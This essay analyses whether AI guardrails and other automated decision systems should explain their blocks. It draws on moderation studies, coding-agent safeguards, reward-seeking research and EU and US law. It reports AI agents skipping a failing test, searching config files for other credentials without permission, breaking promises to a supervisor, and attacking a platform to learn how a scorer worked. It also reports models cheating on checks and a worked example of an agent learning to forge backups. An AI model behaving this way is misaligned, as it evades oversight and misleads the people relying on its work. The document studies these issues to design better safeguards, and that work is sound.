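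Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% said they did not understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again. Some of the 37% may have understood the reason, but it seems unlikely that most of them were trying to get around the rules.

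*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) came closer to an experiment by comparing users who had seen a moderator explain the removal of somebody else's post with similar users who had not. Those who had seen an explanation went on to post more. Matching users accounts for differences that researchers can measure, but other differences between the groups may remain. More posting is also good for a discussion board, but it is not evidence that people follow the rules.

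In a much larger study, *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million removals and similar interventions from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how likely each person was to withdraw from posting or to resist, meaning that moderators kept having to intervene. They counted people who did neither as compliant. Compliance varied with the offence, averaging 0.88 after formatting violations and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content, the lowest of any category.

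Harmful or illegal content accounted for only about 1% of the cases. About half concerned the user's account, for example because it was too new or unverified. An average over all 11.8 million cases is therefore weak evidence about the people it is most important for a guardrail to stop.

Explanations with more logical connectives were also associated with less resistance after formatting violations, where the rule is clear and the mistake easy to correct. Longer explanations were associated with more resistance, and this association was almost five times as strong after harmful or illegal content as after account problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long justification makes the intervention feel more serious and provokes defiance. Another possible reason is that moderators write longer explanations to people who are already causing trouble. The study is observational, and because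 everyone in it received an explanation, it cannot show what would have happened without one.

The figures on later removals all measure whether moderators objected to a person's next posts, not whether those posts did any harm. Someone who learns to express a forbidden message in code will have fewer posts removed and will appear to have reformed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings about explanations leave it unclear whether people follow the rules or evade them, and their own measure of compliance has the same weakness. In Miller and colleagues' terms, the Reddit studies measure the prediction Ŷ but not the outcome Y. By contrast, the Kenyan researchers knew their participants' characteristics from the initial survey, and Camacho and Conover had household surveys that nobody had a reason to falsify, so both could check whether a better score reflected the facts.

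### Why the findings differ

Some of the contrast may therefore come from the measurements. But there are also good reasons to expect people to respond differently in these settings. The first is what they must do to change a verdict. Texts are cheap to send, and an official who alters a form faces no penalty unless somebody notices. In Colombia, the break at 47 was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, who might have noticed. Many of Reddit's rules, by contrast, directly require what the moderators want. If a board requires the date in every title, a user who adds it has met the moderators' goal.

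An operator can measure where its own features lie on this scale. For instance, the online shop could pay trusted employees to make a harmful test script look safe and record how long each disguise takes. Guessing is less reliable. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, some of them researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

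People's motives also differed. The Kenyan app offered everyone money to appear to be someone else, and Colombian mayors could gain votes from every family they moved below a score of 47. Most people whose Reddit posts are removed have little to gain from deceiving a moderator, and many have just misunderstood a rule.

The third difference is between a general rule and the reason for one decision. A Kenyan participant who had the whole formula could compare every possible change before acting and choose the easiest. A Reddit user who is told that a title lacks a date learns about one fault in one post. Explaining only single decisions should therefore lead to less gaming across a population than publishing the formula. But it protects much less against a saboteur with one plan, who may need to know about only one feature.

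No study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say which matters most. A guardrail that explains its blocks gives reasons for single decisions to mostly honest people, as Reddit does, but it may also rely on features that are easy to fake, as the Kenyan app did. A more informative experiment would explain a random half of all blocks and have reviewers check for actual harm in the plans that later passed, not just count later blocks.

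The people in these studies wanted a few dollars, votes, health insurance or a place to post. None of the studies set out to examine people intent on serious harm, and a few such people could easily go unnoticed in the averages. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 users, 10 of them malicious, and all 10 try again. Without explanations, it blocks 198 of the 990 honest users again for repeating their mistake, along with nine of the malicious users. With explanations, it blocks 99 honest users and five malicious users again. Repeat blocks fall from 207 to 104, but part of that fall comes from malicious users getting through, whose number rises from one to five.

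## What current AI safeguards tell users and agents

The borrowers, families and Reddit users in the field studies had days or weeks to react to a decision. A guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions usually returns its decision to the agent, which can resubmit a changed plan within seconds. Anthropic and Cursor, which both make coding agents, send the agent a reason when they block an action. OpenAI offers a classifier that outputs its full reasoning, but advises operators not to show the reasoning to general users.

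### Reasoning for reviewers

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of language models that anyone can download. The operator supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons in words about whether the content breaks the policy before labeling it. It is therefore strictly a policy checker, not a harm predictor. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subjects too nuanced for smaller classifiers, and for cases where explainable labels matter more than speed.

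The reasoning is meant for the people who run the safeguard. According to OpenAI's model card *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the reasoning is only for developers and safety practitioners, and it helps them find faults and trust the decisions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* lists content moderation engineers and managers of safety programmes among the intended users. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends other models for products that people talk to directly.

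If the online shop followed this advice, its engineers could read a page of reasoning about a blocked script, while the employee who wrote the script would see only "Blocked". The shop could also write the employee a short reason. Besides preventing gaming, another reason to keep the raw reasoning internal is that it may repeat harmful content or contain guesses that the model later dropped. But the secrecy protects the shop's policy more than the classifier, because anyone can run the same model at home.

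### Reasons for agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its original mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that people who see so many stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the approvals:

1. A fast filter looks at the proposed action and answers yes or no, without reasoning. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
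2. If the filter flags the action, the same language model looks again and reasons in writing before it decides.
3. If it still judges the action dangerous, the agent gets a refusal with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer path instead of a way around the block.
4. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

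The agent can therefore resolve many blocks before the user has to decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the last step as a permission prompt, which is a kind of appeal to the user. Users can also print and edit the default rules, of which there are more than 20. Anthropic recommends that organisations list the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, so that the classifier doesn't block routine work.

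Anthropic can be this open because auto mode mainly protects users from their own agents. The company lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it exceeds its instructions, it makes an honest mistake, hostile text in a file or web page takes control of it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The list doesn't include malicious users, and the classifier treats users' messages as evidence of what they have authorised. A safeguard against malicious users couldn't let them decide appeals or edit its rules.

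Even agents that mean no harm sometimes try to get around a check. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary test, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the test. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking permission, searched configuration files for other access credentials, which might have been meant for a different task. Both agents were trying to finish the user's task. Distinguishing honest from malicious users is less useful here, because an agent can game a guardrail on behalf of an honest user who never asked it to.

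Auto mode limits how an agent can use the reason for a block to evade the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or tool results. An agent that learns it lacked authorisation therefore cannot get an action approved by writing that the user had agreed to it. In Anthropic's tests, giving the classifier the agent's comments and tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far. In the accounting for withholding, this design lowers g, the help an explanation gives to evasion, without lowering B, its value to an honest user.

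### What the error rates measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | False blocks, real actions | Misses, exceeded instructions | Misses, data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

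At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent whose task needs 500 checked actions still has an 87% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Anthropic argues that the system can tolerate this because a wrongly blocked agent usually retries once and finds another way. Explaining the block plausibly makes that retry more productive, but the tests don't measure by how much.

The 17% is less certain because it comes from 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. If three attempts each had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding before the third refusal stopped it. Repeated attempts at the same action would probably succeed less often, since the classifier would tend to give the same result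 each time, but an agent that made good use of the reasons for each refusal might succeed more often.

Anthropic measured how the classifier judged single actions, not what agents did after reading its reasons, so none of these figures settles the matter. Cursor does report what happened next. It found that about 7% of chats under its Auto-review mode interrupted the user at least once, and that in most blocked cases the agent could use the explanation to continue in a safer, narrower way. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but that figure counts actions rather than chats, so comparing it with the 7% doesn't show the size of any improvement. Like a low rate of removed posts on Reddit, a low interruption rate is also ambiguous, because agents may have repaired their plans or disguised them.

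Such company documents describe what developers intend and a few things they have measured. No published study appears to compare the same harm predictor with and without explanations. Withholding reasons doesn't guarantee that a filter can't be gamed, because people have also evaded filters that return only a verdict. Developers could test the effect of explanations fairly easily with agents by explaining a random half of all blocks and reviewing what then ran, since they can give identical agents identical tasks in a sealed test environment.

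### One reading, many retries and training

An explanation helps an agent more the longer the agent can use it. Suppose a guardrail blocks an agent's deletion script for the online shop and tells the agent that there was no recent backup. If the agent gets one more submission and keeps no record, the explanation affects only one plan. The agent may make a backup or forge one, as an employee might.

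An agent that retries repeatedly can use each reason to decide what to change next. Suppose a script has ten features the agent can change, two of them are at fault, and changing more than two would spoil the script. If the guardrail names one fault at each refusal, the script passes on the third submission. Without reasons, even an agent that knew exactly two features were at fault would have 45 pairs to choose from. If the third refusal in a row ended the session, the agent could try only two pairs after its first submission and would have about a 4% chance of finding the right one.

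Without a limit on refusals, the agent could try all 45 pairs in a few minutes, so withholding explanations would achieve little. With a limit, withholding them hinders an agent trying to repair the script as much as one trying to make a forbidden deletion look safe. The operator can send the agent repairing the script to a person for help, but this causes the interruptions that auto mode is meant to avoid.

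Training has longer-lasting effects. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a developer trains an agent on tasks that a guardrail can block, the guardrail's verdicts affect the score. The agent then learns whatever behaviour gets past the guardrail, and every customer's copy of the agent behaves the same way.

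A small difference in success rates can determine which habit an agent ends up with. Suppose an agent responds to a missing backup by making one 95% of the time and forging one 5% of the time. Making a real backup sometimes takes too long, so the script gets through in 90% of attempts with a real backup and 99% with a forged one. If each round of training scales each response's share in proportion to its success rate, the odds of forgery grow by 10% a round. After 50 rounds, the agent forges 86% of its backups.

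The explanation matters less here than the verdict. It helps the agent think of forging backups early, but forgery becomes common because the agent is rewarded for passing. A developer who withheld every reason but still trained the agent against the verdicts would leave that reward in place. If reviewers instead checked whether the backups worked, and forged ones earned nothing, the same training would eliminate forgery.

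### Models that learn what a grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real models respond to what they have learned about a grader. A model could do what a grader rewards because it shares the grader's aims or because the grader gives the rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these motives when the grader rewards the right thing, so the paper separated them by teaching models that the grader and somebody else wanted opposite things.

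The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one set of documents, the grader preferred programs with double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other set reversed the preferences. Neither choice affects what a program does. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

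Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, leadership opposes f) − logit R(grader opposes f, leadership prefers f),

where f is a feature such as double quotation marks, R is the share of programs with that feature, and logit converts a share into log-odds. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

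The test had to set the two against each other because an earlier version had failed. In that version, a model that learned only what the grader liked could infer that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues tried the new version on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or users, and it identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

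They then applied the test to four stages of the reinforcement learning used to build the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, in a version of the run without safety training. At later stages, the model sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

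In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. An early stage of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. Compared with the honesty grader, the task grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and raised them 68-fold late in training. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports produced a similar pattern.

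The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks hardly changed the model's behaviour, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty greatly improved it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, so the comparison with the model's behaviour before it read them is rough. Still, it suggests that telling such a model what a guardrail checks could make it safer if the guardrail checks the right thing. If the guardrail relied on a proxy, the model would probably pursue the proxy.

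Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model in use, but their experiments concerned the grader used in training. They put the information into the model by further training instead of stating it in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. The results are therefore better evidence about explanations that enter training than about a reason that an agent reads once.

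The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one course project on one model, so it does not overturn the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces models that follow the grader.

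Safety training could also affect how agents respond to guardrail messages. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on its most flawed tasks. The model cheated on graded work but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. A guardrail's message might also signal to a model that it is being graded, although the experiment did not test this.

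Agents may look for the grader even when they are given no explanation. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's early and late stages searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts on tasks designed to reveal such behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation group METR concluded that the agents seemed driven mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Developers who withhold a guardrail's reasons from an agent therefore also need to block the agent's access to the guardrail's code and logs.

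Newer models cheat less on at least one test. The security company Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated 10% of the time or more. Even at these low rates, an agent that met 25 independent opportunities to cheat in a day would have an 18% chance of cheating at least once if it were GPT-6.2 Astra and a 65% chance if it were Claude Fable 5.2.

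Broader training might push the rates up again. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, explains mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Working out what the current grader rewards is useful on every task, unlike a trick that fools only one grader.

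An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be, and this threshold was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

If the prediction holds for guardrails, training an agent against many of them might teach it to identify what each one checks rather than to avoid harm. Written reasons would make those checks easier to identify. A developer can avoid this by leaving the guardrail's verdicts out of the training score, while still letting the agent read the guardrail's reasons when it is doing its tasks. The developer would then need another way to teach the agent which actions are harmful, such as having people review the effects of its actions.

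## Courts, laws and the right to contest a hidden decision

People sometimes have a legal right to the reasons for an automated decision, though an AI agent has no such right when a guardrail blocks it. Courts and legislatures have had to decide how far fear of gaming, or the need to protect a trade secret, can limit people's right to an explanation. Their rulings and laws show how withholding reasons harms the people affected, and anyone who argues for withholding has to consider that harm acceptable.

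### What a blocked user needs a reason for

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that an explanation can help a person affected by an automated decision to understand it, contest it, or get a different one in future. They propose counterfactual explanations as a way to do this without disclosing the model's internal workings.

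When the guardrail blocks the online shop employee's harmless deletion script, it shows only the word "Blocked". The employee cannot tell whether the script, the database or the person who submitted it triggered the block, so they don't learn which scripts are safe to write next time. They could get the script approved by making a backup, but only if they guessed that the guardrail requires one.

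The loss is greatest when the guardrail has made a mistake, such as confusing a test copy of the database with the live one. An employee who knew this could correct it in one sentence and point to the server's name as proof. Without a reason, the employee can only write that the script is harmless, and a saboteur would write the same thing. Giving reasons therefore also helps whoever decides the appeal, because an honest user can answer a specific charge with evidence.

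To contest a block, the employee needs to know which facts the guardrail relied on. Changing the outcome requires knowing which different facts would have led to approval, and this is also what a saboteur most wants to know. An explanation such as "The system recorded this database as live" is useful for an appeal but of little use for evasion, as long as the guardrail gets that fact from the server and not from a comment in the script.

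Other people also lose when nobody outside can see the reasons, because errors and bias may go unnoticed. The guardrail might, for example, wrongly block 1% of harmless scripts from most of the shop's offices but 3% from one office where employees write their comments in another language. Someone there who submits 150 harmless scripts a year would have four or five wrongly blocked instead of one or two, and would probably blame bad luck, even with a full explanation of each block. An auditor who compared 10,000 harmless scripts from each group would find about 300 wrongful blocks from that office and 100 from the others. Giving reasons to individuals therefore doesn't replace giving somebody access to the whole system. A Dutch court had to consider what happens when a government provides neither.

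### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system that linked official records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued the state over it, and a trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how the system worked. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing, debts, education and pensions. A foundation replaced names with codes and compared the linked records with a risk model. Government analysts then examined the cases the model flagged, and the minister sent the agencies concerned a "risk report" on those worth investigating.

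A report could stay on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell people about reports on them, so they found out only if they asked or if an investigation followed.

The state described the model to the court in outline. Each risk indicator carried points, with more points for less probable indicators, and only cases that reached a cut-off counted as potential hits. The state said the model was a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself. The court could not check this because the state disclosed neither the model nor its indicators, saying that disclosure would let citizens adjust their conduct.

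That reason does not distinguish gaming from genuine improvement. One of the few indicators the government had made public was a bank balance that grows exponentially within a year. Another was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. A trader with undeclared income who learns about the second indicator might register the vehicles in a cousin's name, which is gaming. Someone on benefits who learns that the government looks at bank balances might declare the money, which is what the government wants. The court did not have to decide which response was more likely, because it found the law defective on other grounds.

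It applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a state to interfere only where this is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that the government had a pressing need to fight fraud. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. But the court found that the law did too little to protect the people whose data it used:

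- **Defence.** Nobody outside the government could verify how the decision tree worked or what steps it consisted of. The court found it hard to see how a person could defend themselves against a risk report.
- **Bias.** The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. With so much data, the model might have linked fraud to low social status or an immigrant background, and the court had no way to assess whether the government had dealt with this risk.
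- **Oversight.** Analysts did check the flagged cases for errors, but how they made the final selection was secret too. No independent body reviewed a project before it began, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

The court objected to both the secrecy and the amount of data involved, and it ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

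Yet The Hague District Court refused the claimants' request for the risk models used in two projects, partly because they could pursue it in a separate administrative procedure. It added that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the state to disclose the model to them. The court criticised the law for providing neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". This wording suggests that a government might lawfully keep a model from the public if an independent reviewer could examine it.

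A guardrail in an online shop is much less intrusive than SyRI. SyRI searched the records of whole neighbourhoods without the residents' knowledge, whereas the employee chooses to submit a script and knows at once that the guardrail has blocked it. The Convention also directly binds only states, not private employers. A government that used a harm predictor to decide whom to investigate would be a closer parallel.

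### A refused phone contract in Austria

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. Her attempt to learn why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which calls her CK.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but decided that the company had done enough,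 so CK went to court again.

The explanation she had received also appeared to be false. According to the Vienna court that heard the second case, the company's information showed her to have very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. CK could hardly contest the real reasons using an account that contradicted them. Unlike someone who is refused an explanation, a person given a false one may not realize that they lack the real reasons.

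The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose. The list was long:

1. the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula
3. the value she received for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data received the same value
5. a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other items.

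This would have amounted to publishing the rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The operator of a complex system must still explain it. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

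The judges said the main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision. But the form of explanation they suggested is close to a counterfactual explanation, the kind that best shows people how to change the outcome. It may also reveal no less than the formula would, since a single nearest counterfactual is enough to work out a linear rule.

In CK's case this hardly matters for gaming. She could not change her date of birth, and few people would move house to get a €10 phone contract. But knowing that the score depended on her address would have let her point out any error in it, or argue that an address is a poor predictor of whether someone pays their bills. When people cannot change the features a score uses, an explanation can help them contest a decision while barely helping them game it. This does not hold for a guardrail that checks scripts, because its users can rewrite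 almost all of its input.

The company had justified withholding the information by claiming a trade secret. The judges held that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. They also held that EU law requires this balancing to be done case by case, and so rules out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

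No one in the case argued that CK might game the score, so the judgment does not settle whether fear of gaming can justify withholding an explanation. The same procedure could probably handle that argument. The GDPR requires access rights to be balanced against the rights and freedoms of other people, who might include customers whose records a saboteur would delete. It also lets EU countries pass laws that restrict access for purposes such as public security and crime prevention, as long as the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. In either case, the operator would have to persuade someone else that the danger was real.

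Courts are too slow to do this for individual scripts. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then went back to Vienna for a decision. But a company could copy the arrangement on a small scale. For example, the shop could give the full reasoning to a reviewer who did not build the guardrail, and let that person decide within a day what the employee may read.

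### Duties to give reasons, and their exceptions

Legislators have occasionally dealt with gaming more directly than these courts did. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires services that store users' content to give reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their rules. The services must state the facts they relied on, whether they used automated tools, which rule applied and how the user can appeal.

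The duty to give users a statement does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. According to the Act's preamble, this means content spread by intentionally manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. An obvious purpose of the exception is to keep spammers from learning how platforms detected them, although it also spares platforms from writing to millions of fake accounts.

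The exception covers only deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so someone who posts a single threat of violence still receives reasons. It therefore applies to people who are easy to recognise by their behaviour and who would have many chances to use what they learned. A guardrail could similarly withhold explanations from users who submit hundreds of near-identical plans, but a saboteur who submits one script would still receive an explanation.

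The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation protects businesses that sell through online marketplaces or depend on search engines. Article 5 requires the marketplaces and search engines to publish the main parameters that determine how they rank results, and to explain why some matter more than others. Under Article 5(6), they need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

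This exception depends on the information, not on who asks for it. It also sets a standard of proof, which a search engine does not meet by merely suspecting that a seller could misuse a parameter. The Dutch state would also have had trouble meeting it with its single sentence about citizens adjusting their conduct.

American credit law has no comparable exception. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the detailed rules in Regulation B, a lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The equivalent explanations from a guardrail would be "violates data policy" and "probability of harm 0.34; threshold 0.10", and neither would be enough under this rule.

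The duty does not require a lender to disclose its decision rule. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant learns which facts mattered, but not how much each one counted or what value would have been enough.

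A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires disclosure of the four leading factors that lowered a person's credit score. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) say in *The Algorithm Game* that people can clearly use this information to game the system, but that the same law also makes gaming harder. It lets lenders with an authorised purpose obtain a credit report without the applicant's consent, and it encourages other creditors to supply information by shielding them from some lawsuits. An applicant who learns that missed payments lowered the score cannot just claim to have made them, because the lender gets that information from somebody else. Likewise, if a guardrail checks the backup system to see whether a backup exists, telling users that backups matter gives them much less to exploit.

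A newer right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. It applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article has no specific exception for preventing gaming, but other EU or national law can restrict the right.

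On the Act's original timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. The proposed delay included the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86. A company could therefore argue that the right covers few systems until those rules apply. A claimant could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III.

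### Whether these duties reach a harm predictor

None of these laws mentions harm predictors, and most would not cover the shop's guardrail in its ordinary use.

| Duty | What the person receives | Main limit | Does it cover the employee's blocked script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to the logic involved | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Balanced against the rights of others | Unlikely, unless the block is about the person and has serious effects |
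| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Facts, rule applied, use of automation, ways to appeal | No reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content | No; the shop isn't hosting the employee's content |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Main ranking parameters | Nothing that would with reasonable certainty enable consumer deception or harm | No; it concerns rankings |
| US Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | No need to say how or why a factor counted | No; it concerns credit |
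| AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Restrictions in other laws | Not unless the system falls under Annex III |

Under the GDPR, the duty to explain depends largely on what the predictor evaluates. A verdict on a script is mainly a judgement about the script rather than a person, and blocking one script seldom affects someone as much as refusing them a loan. But the shop's predictor also uses the employee's role. If it used the employee's past behaviour as well, and the shop automatically locked the accounts of people with high scores, the shop would be profiling them with potentially serious consequences, and the duty to explain would be hard to avoid.

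In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the EU's top court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A guardrail that blocks everything above a threshold draws on the probability about as strongly as possible. So if the effects on a person were serious enough, the company that runs the predictor could also owe an explanation, even if it only supplies the probability and another company does the blocking.

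The AI Act would apply if the shop used the guardrail's records to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, since Annex III lists systems for that purpose. The annex also lists AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. A harm predictor that checked commands at a power station might well qualify. But Article 86 expressly excludes this category from the right to an explanation, even though these are the places where a harm predictor would protect the most.

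If a social network used a harm predictor to remove posts, Article 17 would require it to give reasons. A bank that used one to refuse credit in the United States would have to name the principal reasons, however complicated the model. It is less clear whether Article 17 covers a chatbot company that closes a user's account, because it is unsettled how far such a company counts as a service that stores users' content.

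For most guardrails, the law lets the operator decide whether to explain a decision, but the statutes are still useful precedents. Lenders in the United States have given reasons for their decisions for decades, even though applicants have plenty to gain from deception, and they have managed this partly by checking facts with third parties. Their experience shows that a decision-maker can operate under a duty to explain, but not that it could do so if one mistaken approval might be catastrophic.

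### When fear of gaming justifies secrecy

Legal scholars disagree about how serious the threat of gaming is, and Bambauer and Zarsky take it more seriously than most. They expect gaming to raise the error rate in nearly all cases, because each person who exploits a proxy weakens its link with the quality it is meant to measure. In extreme cases, a score reflects little except who was willing to game it. They complain that European lawmakers gave people rights to see and correct their data, and to learn the logic of a decision, with hardly any thought for how these rights make gaming easier.

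Bambauer and Zarsky identify four values at stake (autonomy, accuracy, fairness between groups and efficiency), but they decline to rank them and don't conclude that secrecy is right. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, which Bambauer and Zarsky count as a benefit even when other interests outweigh it. Secrecy is only one of the countermoves open to a decision-maker, who can also collect more data, make the model more complicated, change it often or rely on features that people cannot alter. They think none of these is likely to restore the accuracy the system would have had without gaming, and each has its own drawbacks.

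Features that people can't alter are hard to game, but relying on them can leave honest people with no way to change a decision. Forged backups would do little to fool a shop that judged scripts by their author's job title and past record. But an honest employee with the wrong job title could do nothing to get a script approved, and would learn only that from an explanation. Bambauer and Zarsky describe the same problem for job applicants with criminal convictions. Some American states forbid employers to ask about convictions, which pushes them towards other information that applicants may find easier to manipulate.

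Their account of fairness applies less well to guardrails. In their main examples, people compete for something scarce, such as a job, so one applicant's gaming can deprive another of the place. Approvals from a guardrail are not scarce. A saboteur who gets a script through harms honest colleagues only indirectly, through the damage the script does or because the shop then lowers its threshold and blocks more scripts from everyone.

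Bambauer and Zarsky also give an example of how a duty to explain can backfire. American police must tell a defendant how they established probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for a search, and criminal gangs can learn from these disclosures. Police sometimes respond by conducting a second investigation with fresh evidence and disclosing only that one. The purpose is often to hide something unlawful, but they note that police may also want to protect a lawful method from future gaming. An operator who must give reasons and fears gaming might likewise replace the true reason with one that is safe to disclose. CK's case shows how hard it is for the person affected to discover this.

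Cofone and Strandburg are more sceptical of the threat. They would discount the argument for secrecy unless the decision relies on loose proxies, people can alter the features it uses, those changes would lead to mistaken decisions, and the changes are worth making, both singly and in whatever combination is needed. Even if all four conditions hold, the benefits of disclosure may still outweigh some gaming. The test applies to each piece of information separately, so it can support withholding one part of an explanation but not another.

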